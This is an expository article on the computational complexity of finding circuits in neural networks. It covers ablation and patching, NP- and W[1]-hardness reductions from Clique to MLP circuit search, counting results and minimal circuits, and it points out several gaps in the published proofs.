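# Computational complexity of circuit localisation in neural networks

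## What it means to locate a circuit, and how hardness is measured

Circuit localisation is the search, inside a trained neural network, for a small set of neurons that is responsible for one particular behaviour. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens between a network's input and its output. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem must grow, whatever the method, as the instances get larger. This matters for circuit localisation because today's networks are very large and the number of possible circuits in them is far larger, so a method that does well on a toy network may be impractical on a real one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), the first systematic study of the subject, defines the main kinds of circuit search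 as exact mathematical problems and proves that many of them are hard.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. Given the sentence "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the keys to", a competent model continues with "Anna". Some part of the network must register that Tom occurs twice and that the keys therefore go to the other person. In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task, called indirect object identification, in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Researchers doing such work hope that a fairly small part of the network performs the task, and that whatever the network needs for spelling, French or football results hardly matters for it.

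In the theory, a circuit is a subset of the network's neurons together with the connections among them. Practical work on language models often uses larger units to keep the search manageable, but Adolfi and colleagues treat every neuron separately. A small circuit is useful because it gives a short explanation of a behaviour and shows where an engineer could intervene to change that behaviour or switch it off.

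The oldest tool for testing a candidate circuit is ablation, which means removing some neurons, so that they contribute zero, and running the network again. If the network no longer produces "Anna", the removed neurons mattered. One can also remove everything except the candidate. If what remains still produces "Anna", the candidate is a sufficient circuit.

Critics of ablation object that zero is an arbitrary value. If a neuron's activation is normally around 5 and never near 0, setting it to 0 may push the rest of the network into a state that no real text would produce. Clamping avoids this by fixing neurons at some other chosen value. Patching takes the value from a second run. For example, a researcher runs the model on the altered sentence "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Anna handed the keys to", where the right answer is "Tom", and during the run overwrites the activations of a few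 neurons with those recorded on the original sentence. If the model now answers "Anna", those neurons carry the information about who gets the keys.

Each test takes only one or a few runs of the network, but there can be far too many candidates to test them all. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 subsets of neurons, about 2 × 10^90. This number alone doesn't prove that the search is intractable, because an algorithm may not need to check most of the candidates. For example, a navigation device quickly finds the shortest route between two cities without examining most of the possible routes. *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) makes the same point about experiments on animal brains. Proving that no such shortcut exists requires a different kind of argument, which needs an exact description of the network.

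### The network in the proofs

The proofs use the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which is about the simplest network still in serious use. Its neurons stand in layers, and every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight of the connection, adds the products together, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and passes on the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not. This last operation, max(0, x), goes by the name of ReLU. In matrix form, with h₀ the input, W the weights and b the biases of layer i,

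hᵢ = max(0, hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ).

Weights and biases are rational numbers. If a construction has no connection between two neurons, the weight between them is 0.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results transfer "to some extent" to neuron-level searches in transformers, the networks behind current language models, because transformers contain MLPs. The hedge is fair, since transformers also have other parts that the proofs don't cover.

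The final layer steps its sum to a plain 0 or 1, and here there is a snag. Adolfi and colleagues print two versions of the step. Their general definition of the network gives 1 if the sum is 0 or more. Their appendix on sufficient circuits gives 1 only if the sum is above 0. The two differ at exactly one value, but the proofs hit that value constantly. Suppose the output neuron has bias 0 and somebody removes every neuron that feeds it. The sum is then 0. Under "0 or more" the network outputs 1 with nothing left inside it, and an empty shell would count as a sufficient circuit for any behaviour whose answer is 1. The proofs need the strict version: **the output is 1 only if the sum is above 0.**

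*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build logic gates from such neurons, assuming that all incoming values are 0 or 1.

| Gate | Weights | Bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | −1 | 1 | 1 if the input is 0, otherwise 0 |
| AND of n inputs | 1 on each | −(n − 1) | 1 if all n inputs are 1, otherwise 0 |
| OR of n inputs | a NOT on each input, an AND of the results, a NOT on that | as for NOT and AND | 1 if at least one input is 1, otherwise 0 |
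| Identity | 1 | 0 | the input, unchanged |

An AND of three inputs has bias −2. If all three inputs are 1, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1. If two are 1, the sum is 0, and if fewer are, it is negative and ReLU turns it into 0. The OR in the table is built from NOTs and an AND because a single neuron with weights 1 and bias 0 would output 2 when two inputs are 1, making the sums in later gates wrong. For inputs 1 and 0, the first NOTs give 0 and 1, the AND gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the last NOT gives 1. The identity gate carries a value across a layer, which is necessary because connections never skip one.

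The AND gate has the same problem with the step. If a two-input AND is the output neuron and only one input is 1, its sum is 0, and the looser convention wrongly gives 1. Barceló and colleagues, who use the looser convention throughout, avoid this by adding a final neuron with weight 2 and bias −1. Its sum is always 1 or −1, so it works under either convention.

Barceló and colleagues use these pieces to prove that a fast procedure can turn any logical formula made of AND, OR and NOT into an MLP that computes the same thing. Most of the hardness comes from this conversion. A method guaranteed to work on every network must also work on networks built from formulas, even though nobody trains networks like these.

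### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theory usually studies yes-or-no questions, so "find the smallest circuit" becomes "is there a circuit with at most u neurons?" A proof that this question is hard also shows that finding the smallest circuit is hard, because anyone who can find that circuit can answer the question by comparing its size with u.

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every instance of size n in at most about n^c steps, for some fixed c. Such running times are called polynomial, and theorists use them as the working definition of "fast". A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, though finding that evidence may be harder. Every problem in P is also in NP. Almost all specialists believe that NP is larger, but nobody has proved it.

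The standard examples come from graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with some pairs joined by lines (edges). A graph with four vertices is enough to show how the examples differ. In this graph, A, B and C are all joined to each other, and D is joined only to C.

| Problem | Question | In the example graph |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover | Are there k vertices that touch every edge? | Yes for k = 2: A and C |
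| Clique | Are there k vertices that are all joined to each other? | Yes for k = 3: A, B and C |
| Dominating Set | Are there k vertices such that every other vertex is joined to one of them? | Yes for k = 1: C |

All three are in NP, because a proposed set can be checked in polynomial time. They are also NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into each of them in polynomial time. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so if P and NP differ, no such algorithm exists.

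The translation, called a reduction, is a fast procedure that turns any instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same answer. If X is hard, Y must be hard too, because a fast method for Y would also give a fast method for X. To prove that a question about networks is hard, one therefore translates a hard graph problem into the network question, not the reverse.

Barceló and colleagues give a reduction short enough to carry out by hand. Their question is whether changing at most k of a network's input values can change its output. They start from Vertex Cover. For the example graph, make one input per vertex and build the formula

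(A or B) and (A or C) and (B or C) and (C or D),

with one bracket for each edge. Turn it into an MLP with the gates above and set every input to 0. No bracket holds, so the output is 0. Switching C to 1 satisfies three brackets and leaves (A or B) unsatisfied. Switching A and C satisfies all four, and the output jumps to 1. The smallest number of switches that changes the output is 2, which is the size of the smallest vertex cover, and the match is no accident: a set of switches satisfies every bracket exactly when the corresponding vertices touch every edge. So whoever could answer the network question quickly for all MLPs could solve Vertex Cover quickly for all graphs.

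The class Σp2, which is larger than NP, covers questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all cases, a quick check passes?" It applies when a circuit has to work on every possible input.

An NP-hardness proof shows that, if P and NP differ, no fast algorithm solves every instance correctly. A fast algorithm might still solve most instances, or all the ones that matter in practice. Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues point out in *Parameterized Algorithms* that real instances are not worst-case instances, and that worst-case estimates can be far too pessimistic. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that so little is known about the structure of trained networks that one should first find out what is solvable without any assumptions. That is a good reason to start with the worst case, and also to ask next which assumptions would make the problem easier.

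### Parameters, and the difference between 2^k and n^k

Downey (2012) argues in *A Parameterized Complexity Tutorial* that in real life we always know something about a problem besides its size. Someone searching for a circuit may know that the network has only a few layers, or may want only circuits of at most ten neurons. Parameterised complexity calls such a number the parameter, k, and measures its effect on the running time separately from the effect of the total size, n.

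In Vertex Cover, a small k limits the search. The search picks any edge not yet covered. At least one of its two ends must be in the cover, so the search tries each in turn and continues with the remaining edges and one fewer vertex to choose. In the example graph with k = 2, suppose it starts with the edge between A and B. Taking A leaves the edges from B to C and from C to D, with one vertex still to choose. Taking B next would leave the edge from C to D uncovered with no vertices left to choose, while taking C covers both edges. Each step has two options and there are at most k steps, so there are at most about 2^k branches, and the work on each grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

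Compare that with brute force, which goes through all sets of k vertices. For n = 10,000 and k = 10, 2^k times n comes to about 10 million steps. The number of 10-element subsets is about 3 × 10^33. A machine that does a billion steps per second needs a hundredth of a second for the 10 million. For the subsets it needs nearly 10^17 years, some six million times the age of the universe. (The bound that Fomin and colleagues prove for their version of the search carries an extra factor of k, which makes it 100 million steps and a tenth of a second.)

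A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where f is any computable function and c is a constant independent of k. Vertex Cover, for example, is in FPT. The class XP requires only time f(k) · n^g(k), which is polynomial for each fixed k, but with an exponent that can grow with k. Brute-force search over k-element subsets is the typical example. Colouring a graph so that neighbours differ is NP-complete with only three colours, so with the number of colours as the parameter, the problem is not even in XP unless P equals NP.

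Better algorithms can reduce the function f, as they have for Vertex Cover, which is NP-complete. Leaving out factors that depend on n, simple branching gives 2^50, or about 10^15, for k = 50. The best method in 2012, according to Downey, gives 1.2738^k, or about 180,000. Harris and Narayanaswamy (2022), in *A faster algorithm for Vertex Cover parameterized by solution size*, reduced this to 1.25284^k, or about 78,000. Downey also reported in 2012 that one team routinely solved biological instances with millions of vertices and covers in the thousands.

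Nobody has found anything comparable for Clique with k as parameter. In Vertex Cover, at least one endpoint of any uncovered edge must be in the cover, which narrows the choice to two vertices, but nothing similar narrows it in Clique. Fomin and colleagues report that, under reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to k, so naive search is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. For Dominating Set, Downey writes that essentially the only known algorithm is to try all possibilities. He imagines a data set of 10^12 points with about 50 conflicts to remove. The search is feasible if the conflicts form a Vertex Cover problem, but if they form a Dominating Set problem, it has to go through (10^12)^50, or 10^600, possibilities.

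Theorists sort such problems into classes called W[1], W[2] and so on. Clique is W[1]-complete, as Barceló and colleagues recall, and Dominating Set is W[2]-complete, according to lecture notes from the University of New South Wales. Each problem can be written as a logical formula, to be made true by setting k of its variables to true. The number in brackets is roughly the number of layers of big gates in that formula. For Clique, the formula has a condition for every pair of vertices with no edge between them, which is that they are not both chosen. Each condition involves only two variables, and one big AND combines the conditions, so there is one layer. For Dominating Set, each vertex needs an OR over itself and all its neighbours, which may number in the thousands, and a big AND combines the ORs, so there are two layers.

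FPT is contained in W[1], which is contained in W[2]. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it by a reduction that respects the parameter, and W[2]-hardness is defined in the same way. If FPT and W[1] differ, no W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard problem is in FPT. Their separation is a conjecture, analogous to the classical conjecture that P differs from NP. It is the stronger conjecture, because P = NP would imply FPT = W[1]. Every W[1]-hardness and W[2]-hardness result about circuits depends on it to rule out an FPT algorithm.

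Hitting Set is the fourth model problem. Given a collection of sets and a number k, are there k elements such that every set contains at least one of them? Vertex Cover is the special case in which each set consists of the two endpoints of an edge. Dominating Set is the special case with one set per vertex, containing the vertex and its neighbours. In the example graph, those sets are {A, B, C} for both A and B, {A, B, C, D} for C and {C, D} for D, all of which contain C. Because Dominating Set is a special case with the same k, Hitting Set is W[2]-hard. But if no set has more than three elements, the branching method works again, with three choices instead of two. Bläsius's *Lower Bounds* therefore lists this restricted version next to Vertex Cover in FPT.

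A problem can also change class under a different parameter. Clique is W[1]-hard when the parameter is k, the size of the clique, but it is in FPT when the parameter is d, the largest number of neighbours that any vertex has. This is because all the other vertices of a clique must be among the at most d neighbours of any one of its vertices, which leaves at most 2^d subsets to try for each starting vertex. Fomin and colleagues call this feasible for d = 20 even in quite large graphs. A claim that finding circuits is W[1]-hard is therefore of little use unless the parameter is specified.

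### When a reduction carries the parameter over

Ordinary reductions are too crude for this finer theory. Independent Set, which asks for k vertices no two of which are joined, is W[1]-complete. A set of vertices is independent exactly when the remaining vertices cover every edge. In the example graph, B and D are independent, and the other vertices, A and C, form a vertex cover. So a graph with n vertices has an independent set of size k exactly when it has a vertex cover of size n − k. This gives a valid reduction from Independent Set to Vertex Cover, which proves that Vertex Cover is NP-hard.

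Reducing Independent Set to Vertex Cover changes the parameter from k to n − k, so it does not prove that Vertex Cover, which is in FPT, is W[1]-hard. For n = 10,000 and k = 10, the new parameter is 9,990, and an algorithm that takes 2^9,990 steps is useless for solving the original problem. An fpt-reduction must therefore also keep **the new parameter at most some function of the old one**, whatever n is. The function can be k, k², or 2^k, but it cannot depend on n. The reductions between Independent Set and Clique meet this condition in both directions, because swapping edges and non-edges turns an independent set of size k into a clique of size k, and vice versa.

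When a hardness proof covers several parameters together, each of them must meet the condition. If the recipe turns every Clique instance into a network with, say, four layers, then depth is constant and meets the condition, so restricting the problem to shallow networks does not make it tractable. But if the recipe needs one neuron per vertex in some layer, width grows with the graph and violates the condition, so the proof does not establish hardness for narrow networks.

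### The parameters of networks and circuits

Adolfi and colleagues study seven numbers of the given network:

- the number of layers (depth)
- the largest number of neurons in any layer (width)
- the total number of neurons
- the number of input neurons
- the number of output neurons
- the largest weight
- the largest bias

The requested circuit has the same seven quantities, which makes fourteen in total. Some of these are related. A circuit that must reproduce the network's output has to keep all of the network's input and output neurons, so the circuit and the network have the same number of each. The total number of neurons is at most depth times width.

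The hardness theorems do not bound every parameter at once, because doing so can limit the size of the whole network. If the parameter is N, the number of neurons in the network, then trying all 2^N subsets already counts as fixed-parameter tractable, so the result is uninformative. The same happens if depth and width are both parameters. In the informative cases, the network can still grow when the parameters are fixed. The obvious hope is that the problem is tractable when depth is small, since a network can have billions of weights but only dozens or hundreds of layers. Circuit size is another obvious candidate, since people are looking for small circuits.

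If a problem is in FPT for some set of parameters, it stays in FPT when more are added, because the same algorithm still works. If it is W[1]-hard for a set of parameters taken together, it is W[1]-hard for every subset of them. A single proof of hardness for depth, weights, biases and circuit size together therefore also proves hardness for depth alone, circuit size alone, and every other combination of the four.

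*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024), a forerunner of the 2025 paper, includes the given network's width but not its depth in the set of parameters for which it claims W[1]-hardness. The set should include depth instead of width, as it does in the 2025 paper. The network constructed in the proof has four layers and one neuron for every vertex and every edge of the graph, so its depth is constant but its width is not bounded by k.

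### Where the question came from

Two lines of work led to these results, one of which began with explanations of single decisions. Barceló and colleagues wanted to test the common claim that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks, and proposed measuring interpretability by how hard it is to compute an explanation. They found that computing the smallest number of input values that must change to alter a decision takes polynomial time for decision trees and single-layer linear models, but is NP-complete for MLPs. They also used parameterised complexity to compare shallow and deep MLPs. Under assumptions about a relative of the W classes, and with limits on the number of digits in the weights, the same problem is strictly easier for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues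 (2025) credit Barceló and colleagues' paper with the term "computational interpretability" and count the work on circuits as part of the same programme. But that earlier paper only addresses questions about inputs. According to Adolfi and colleagues, one of its co-authors, Subercaseaux, named the problem of finding which neurons are responsible for a network's behaviour as open in 2020.

The other line of work came from neuroscience, where researchers were already asking about neurons. Ramaswamy imagined an experimenter who can silence any set of neurons in an animal and see whether a behaviour survives. He defined sufficient circuits (which he calls degenerate), minimal circuits, which lose the behaviour if any neuron is removed, and minimum circuits, which are the smallest sufficient ones. He also defined vital sets, which share at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so silencing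 them always abolishes the behaviour. He then gave reductions from NP-complete problems to six questions about such sets. He concludes that, unless P equals NP, the number of experiments must in general grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This is somewhat stronger than NP-hardness supports, because NP-hardness would rule out polynomial methods but not methods whose growth is between polynomial and exponential. Even a polynomial method might not help much, because he estimates that most animals have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives, so one experiment per second would not be enough to test each neuron once.

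In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) assumed a complete wiring diagram and the power to observe and perturb everything. They proved that finding a circuit sufficient for a behaviour is still hard, even when an approximate answer is enough. This matters for artificial networks because researchers normally have this full access to them, and many had expected it to make the search much easier.

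But both neuroscience papers describe the network as a general graph, and Adolfi and colleagues state that such results cannot inform circuit discovery in artificial networks. A hard instance might need wiring that no layered ReLU network has. So in 2024 Adolfi and colleagues used Barceló and colleagues' definition of the MLP, including its logic gates. They proved that it is hard to decide whether a circuit of at most a given size reproduces the MLP's output on one input, and also hard to decide whether one does so on every input. The 2025 paper adds questions about ablation, clamping and patching, and several others. Its reductions start from problems including Clique, Vertex Cover, Dominating Set and Hitting Set.

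## The smallest circuit that works on one input

The bounded local sufficient circuit problem is the simplest of the circuit problems that Adolfi and colleagues define. Given an MLP, one input and a size limit u, the task is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, or to report that none exists. "Bounded" refers to the size limit and "local" to the single input. In the language model example, the input would be the sentence about Anna and Tom, and a circuit that output "Anna" would be sufficient even if it failed on every other sentence.

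Researchers usually want a circuit that works on many inputs, since one that works on a single sentence may fail on another. The single-input problem is still a good place to start, because any hardness it has can't come from having to check many inputs.

A proposed circuit is easy to check by counting its neurons, running it on the input and comparing its output with the network's. A layered network of 300 neurons has at most 22,500 connections, so a run takes at most that many multiplications, and the numbers gain only a limited number of digits per layer. The circuit itself is short, easily checked evidence for a "yes" answer, so the problem is in NP. Finding the circuit is hard, as a reduction from Clique shows.

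### From a graph to a network

The reduction takes a graph and a number k and builds a network whose small sufficient circuits correspond to the graph's cliques of k vertices. Each such clique has m = k(k − 1)/2 edges, one for each pair of vertices. The network has four layers, and all the connections in the table have weight 1.

| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Receives from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one | 0 | the input value |
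| Vertices | one for each vertex | 0 | the input neuron |
| Edges | one for each edge | −1 | the vertex neurons at the two ends of the edge |
| Output | one | −(m − 1) | all the edge neurons |

The input value is 1, and the size limit u is m + k + 2. That is exactly enough for the k vertices and m edges of a clique, plus the input and output neurons, which every circuit has to keep.

As an example, suppose a graph has five vertices, a to e, and the edges ab, ac, bc, cd and de, and let k be 3. Then m is also 3. The network has 1 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 12 neurons, the output neuron has bias −2, and the size limit is 8. When the whole network runs, the input neuron sends 1 to every vertex neuron, which passes it on. Each edge neuron is a two-input AND gate, so it computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output neuron adds the five edge neurons' outputs to its bias, giving 5 − 2 = 3, and its step function turns this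 into 1.

The triangle abc gives a circuit that does the same. Its eight neurons are the input neuron, the vertex neurons a, b and c, the edge neurons ab, ac and bc, and the output neuron. Each edge neuron outputs 1, so the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is 1.

Other choices fail. If the circuit uses the vertices c, d and e, only the edge neurons cd and de can be active, because the graph has no edge between c and e. The sum is then 2 − 2 = 0, so the output is 0. The edges ab, ac and cd make the sum high enough, but they touch four vertices, so the circuit needs nine neurons.

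### Why a small circuit must be a clique

Proving the reduction correct means showing that the graph has a clique of k vertices exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit within the limit.

If the graph has a clique of size k, the circuit consists of the clique's k vertex neurons, the m edge neurons between them, and the input and output neurons, for a total of m + k + 2. Each of these edge neurons receives 1 from both of its vertex neurons and outputs 1. The output neuron's sum is m − (m − 1) = 1, so the circuit outputs 1, as the whole network does.

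For the converse, take any circuit of at most m + k + 2 neurons that outputs 1. Each edge neuron outputs at most 1, and the output neuron has bias −(m − 1), so its sum is above 0 only if at least m edge neurons are active. The circuit also contains the input and output neurons, so it has at most k vertex neurons. An edge neuron is active only if the circuit contains the vertex neurons at both its ends, so at least m edges of the graph run between at most k vertices. A set of k vertices has only m pairs, and a smaller set has fewer than m. The circuit therefore contains exactly k vertex neurons, and an edge joins every pair of the corresponding vertices, so these vertices form a clique.

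Building the network takes polynomial time, so the circuit problem is NP-hard. It is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. In their appendix, Adolfi and colleagues add limits on the circuit's depth and width, but these don't change the answer when k is at least 3, because every circuit within the size limit also meets them.

The proof depends on the strict step. If a sum of 0 gave output 1, the seven neurons input, c, d, e, cd, de and output would count as a sufficient circuit even though c, d and e do not form a triangle. A bias of −(m − ½) avoids this, because the sum is then at least ½ when m or more edge neurons are active and at most −½ otherwise. The network therefore behaves the same whether a sum of 0 gives output 0 or 1.

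There is also an unstated assumption that the graph has at least m edges. Suppose k is 4 in the example. Then m is 6, the output neuron has bias −5, and the whole network computes 5 − 5 = 0 and outputs 0. A circuit made of the input neuron, the vertex neuron a, the edge neuron ab and the output neuron also outputs 0, because ab stays at 0 when the vertex neuron b is missing. So the answer to the circuit question is "yes", even though the graph has no clique of four vertices.

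Counting the graph's edges before building the network repairs the reduction. If there are fewer than m, the graph has no clique of size k, so the reduction can return a fixed network for which the answer is "no". An example is the network built from a path of four vertices with k = 3. All three of the path's edges are needed, and they touch all four vertices, so the only circuit that outputs 1 is the whole network. It has nine neurons, one more than the limit.

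The network outputs 1 on input 1 and, as long as the graph has enough edges, 0 on input 0. It therefore just copies its input, and two runs are enough to find that out. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the proof for a single input still works even if the input neuron has weight 0 and bias 1, so that it sends 1 whatever the input. They attribute the difficulty to having to choose one subcircuit from exponentially many. Knowing exactly what a network computes does not, in general, make it easy to find the smallest part that computes the same thing.

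### Shallow networks and small circuits

The same construction shows that a parameter does not make the problem easier if its value stays bounded by a function of k as the graph grows.

| Quantity | In the example | In general, for k of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of network and circuit | 4 | 4 |
| Input neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Output neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias, ignoring the sign | 2 | m − 1 |
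| Width of the circuit | 3 | m |
| Size of the circuit | 8 | m + k + 2 |
| Width of the network | 5 | number of vertices or edges, whichever is larger |
| Size of the network | 12 | vertices + edges + 2 |

When k is fixed, only the width and size of the given network grow with the graph. The network's other five parameters and all seven of the circuit's parameters are constants or depend only on k. For example, when k = 3 the largest bias is m − 1 = 2, and the edge neurons' bias of −1 never exceeds it. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the problem is W[1]-hard with these twelve parameters taken together. It is therefore also W[1]-hard for each of their 4,095 nonempty subsets.

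The problem keeps its full difficulty in networks with only four layers, because the vertex and edge layers can be arbitrarily wide. For example, a graph with 10,000 vertices and a million edges gives a network with a million neurons in a single layer, even for k = 3. Looking only for small circuits doesn't help either, even if the network is also shallow and has small weights.

The proof leaves open whether the problem is easier for narrow networks. The problem is in FPT when parameterised by total network size, because it can be solved by brute force over all subsets of neurons.

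### How the running time depends on circuit size

A simple search takes roughly N^u time, where N is the number of neurons in the network and u is the maximum number in the circuit. It runs every circuit of at most u neurons on the input, and there are at most (N + 1)^u of them. The problem is therefore in XP when circuit size is the parameter, which is compatible with its W[1]-hardness. Every circuit must include the input and output neurons, so the search only has to choose hidden neurons, but there are about 1.4 × 10^18 ways to choose even 10 hidden neurons from 300.

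A cleverer algorithm might have a smaller exponent, as some do for Clique. According to *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), fast matrix multiplication finds a clique of k vertices among n in time n^(ωk/3) when k is divisible by 3. Here n^ω is the time for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, and ω is now known to be at most 9/4. For k = 9 this gives n^6.75 instead of n^9, but the exponent still grows in proportion to k.

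The usual argument that it has to grow like this assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with at most three variables, can all be true at once. *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) explains that if ETH is true, no algorithm solves Clique in time f(k) · n^o(k), whatever the function f.

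For circuits, the same argument gives a weaker bound, because the circuit needs a neuron for every edge of the clique as well as for every vertex. The circuit size u is k(k + 1)/2 + 2, so a clique of 10 vertices becomes a circuit of 57 neurons, and k is roughly the square root of 2u. The network has at most about n² neurons, so converting from N to n at most doubles the exponent. An algorithm for circuits with running time f(u) · N^o(√u) would therefore contradict the bound for Clique, but one with running time N^√u would not.

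This leaves a large gap between the lower bound and simple search. To find a circuit of 57 neurons in a network with one input and one output, simple search chooses 55 hidden neurons, so its exponent is 55. The exponent in the lower bound grows with the square root of the circuit size, which here is between 7 and 8. The bound describes only how the exponent grows, so it gives no minimum running time for any particular size. Closing the gap would require either a better algorithm for finding circuits or a reduction in which the circuit grows more slowly than k².

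Even the weaker bound has been in doubt since autumn 2026. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recounts that OpenAI released a preprint on 26 October reporting a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, and that Anthropic independently reported another later that month. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n) and treat ETH as refuted. The improvement grows extremely slowly with the number of variables, n. Ignoring the constant hidden in the O and taking logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still 0.97n.

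The result isn't quite settled. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that the proof system Lean had verified OpenAI's proof with a slightly weaker running time, which is still enough to refute ETH. It also reported that Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, were organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the refutations as claims.

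If they are correct, the square-root bound for circuits no longer has a proof, and neither does the Clique bound it came from, though neither bound has been shown to be false. The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues are unaffected, because they assume only P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but nobody has proved the converse, so FPT and W[1] may well differ even if ETH fails.

Molter describes a hypothesis by Szeider that would restore the old bound. It concerns the problem of finding a clique with one vertex from each row in a graph whose vertices form a grid of k rows and k columns. Trying all k^k choices takes 2^O(k log k) time, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm takes only 2^o(k log k) time. Szeider derives from this that Clique has no f(k) · n^o(k) algorithm, and the square-root bound for circuits would follow as before. The new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to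 contradict the hypothesis, but it is weaker support than ETH used to be because it derives the hardness of one clique problem from the assumed hardness of another.

### One circuit or many

A sufficient circuit may not be the only one. If a thousand quite different circuits of the same size reproduce the behaviour, the one that the search happened to return is a poor explanation of it. Adolfi and colleagues note that such redundancy makes a circuit easier for a heuristic search to find but also creates more competing explanations.

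The reduction from Clique preserves the number of solutions. Every sufficient circuit within the size limit consists of exactly the vertex and edge neurons of one clique, plus the input and output neurons, so these circuits correspond one to one with the cliques of k vertices. (Graphs with fewer than m edges again need separate treatment.) In the example, abc is the only triangle, and there is only one sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons. Adding an edge between c and e creates a second triangle, cde, and a second sufficient circuit of eight neurons. The two circuits both reproduce the output perfectly, but they share only the input and output neurons and the neuron for c.

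No circuit within the limit contains an unneeded neuron, so the count here is the same whether it includes circuits of exactly eight neurons, those of at most eight, or only the minimal ones among them.

The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, which involve counting the pieces of evidence for a yes answer instead of deciding whether any exist. Counting the vertex covers of a given size is #P-complete, meaning it is in #P and as hard as any problem there. When edges and non-edges are swapped, each vertex cover of n − k vertices corresponds to exactly one clique of k vertices, and each clique corresponds to exactly one circuit in the network. Counting the sufficient circuits within a size limit is therefore #P-complete too. By Toda's theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP and even in Σp2.

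#W[1] relates to W[1] as #P relates to NP. Counting cliques is #W[1]-hard with k as the parameter, and the reduction carries this over to circuits for the same twelve parameters. So if the standard conjectures hold, counting is not fixed-parameter tractable either, even for someone who looks only at small circuits in shallow networks.

Even a rough estimate of the count is hard to guarantee. An algorithm that was always right to within a factor of a million would still have to return 0 when there was no circuit and a positive number when there was one, so it would solve the NP-complete problem.

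It is also hard to find out whether a known circuit is the only one. Take any graph and add k new vertices that are joined to each other and to nothing else. The network for the enlarged graph has one circuit that everyone knows about, the one for the new vertices. It has another exactly when the original graph contains a clique of size k. Deciding whether a known circuit has a rival of the same size or smaller is therefore NP-hard, and also W[1]-hard for the twelve parameters. (The added clique also guarantees that the graph has at least m edges.)

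### Minimal circuits without a size limit

Without a size limit, finding a sufficient circuit is trivial, because the whole network is one. The whole network may no longer qualify if the circuit must also be minimal, meaning that removing any neuron or group of neurons breaks it. With a size limit, requiring minimality doesn't change whether a circuit exists, since every sufficient circuit within the limit contains a minimal one. Without a limit, a minimal circuit always exists, and the problem is to find one. Adolfi and colleagues list this problem as open.

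An obvious method is to go through the neurons and delete each one whose removal leaves the output unchanged. The corresponding method for vertex covers starts with all the vertices and drops each one that the cover doesn't need. A single pass produces a minimal cover, because a vertex that is needed at some stage is still needed when the cover gets smaller.

Circuits are less well behaved, because neurons can inhibit one another. One example is a network of seven neurons, again with input 1. Neurons p, q and r in the second layer copy the input. The third layer has neurons s = max(0, p + q − 1) and t = max(0, 3r − p − q). The output neuron outputs 1 if 2s + t − 2 is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

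| Removed | s | t | Sum at the output neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p, or q | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s | – | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| t | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| p, q and s | – | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Removing any single hidden neuron changes the output, so the one-by-one method returns all seven neurons. But removing p, q and s together leaves a sufficient circuit of four. Confirming that a circuit is minimal may therefore require testing groups of neurons, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

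The same difficulty affects some of the counting results. Adolfi and colleagues state that counting the minimal circuits for one input is #P-complete, with or without a size limit. To place the problem in #P, they need a quick way to check that a given circuit is minimal, and they assume one without describing it. Their argument therefore supports #P-hardness but not completeness.

Without a size limit, the hardness proof also needs an extra condition. The proof uses a different network, built from Vertex Cover, and the counts match only if every non-input neuron in a circuit must receive a connection from another neuron in the circuit. Without this condition, NOT gates that have lost their inputs still output 1 because of their bias, and the network has only one minimal circuit, whatever the graph.

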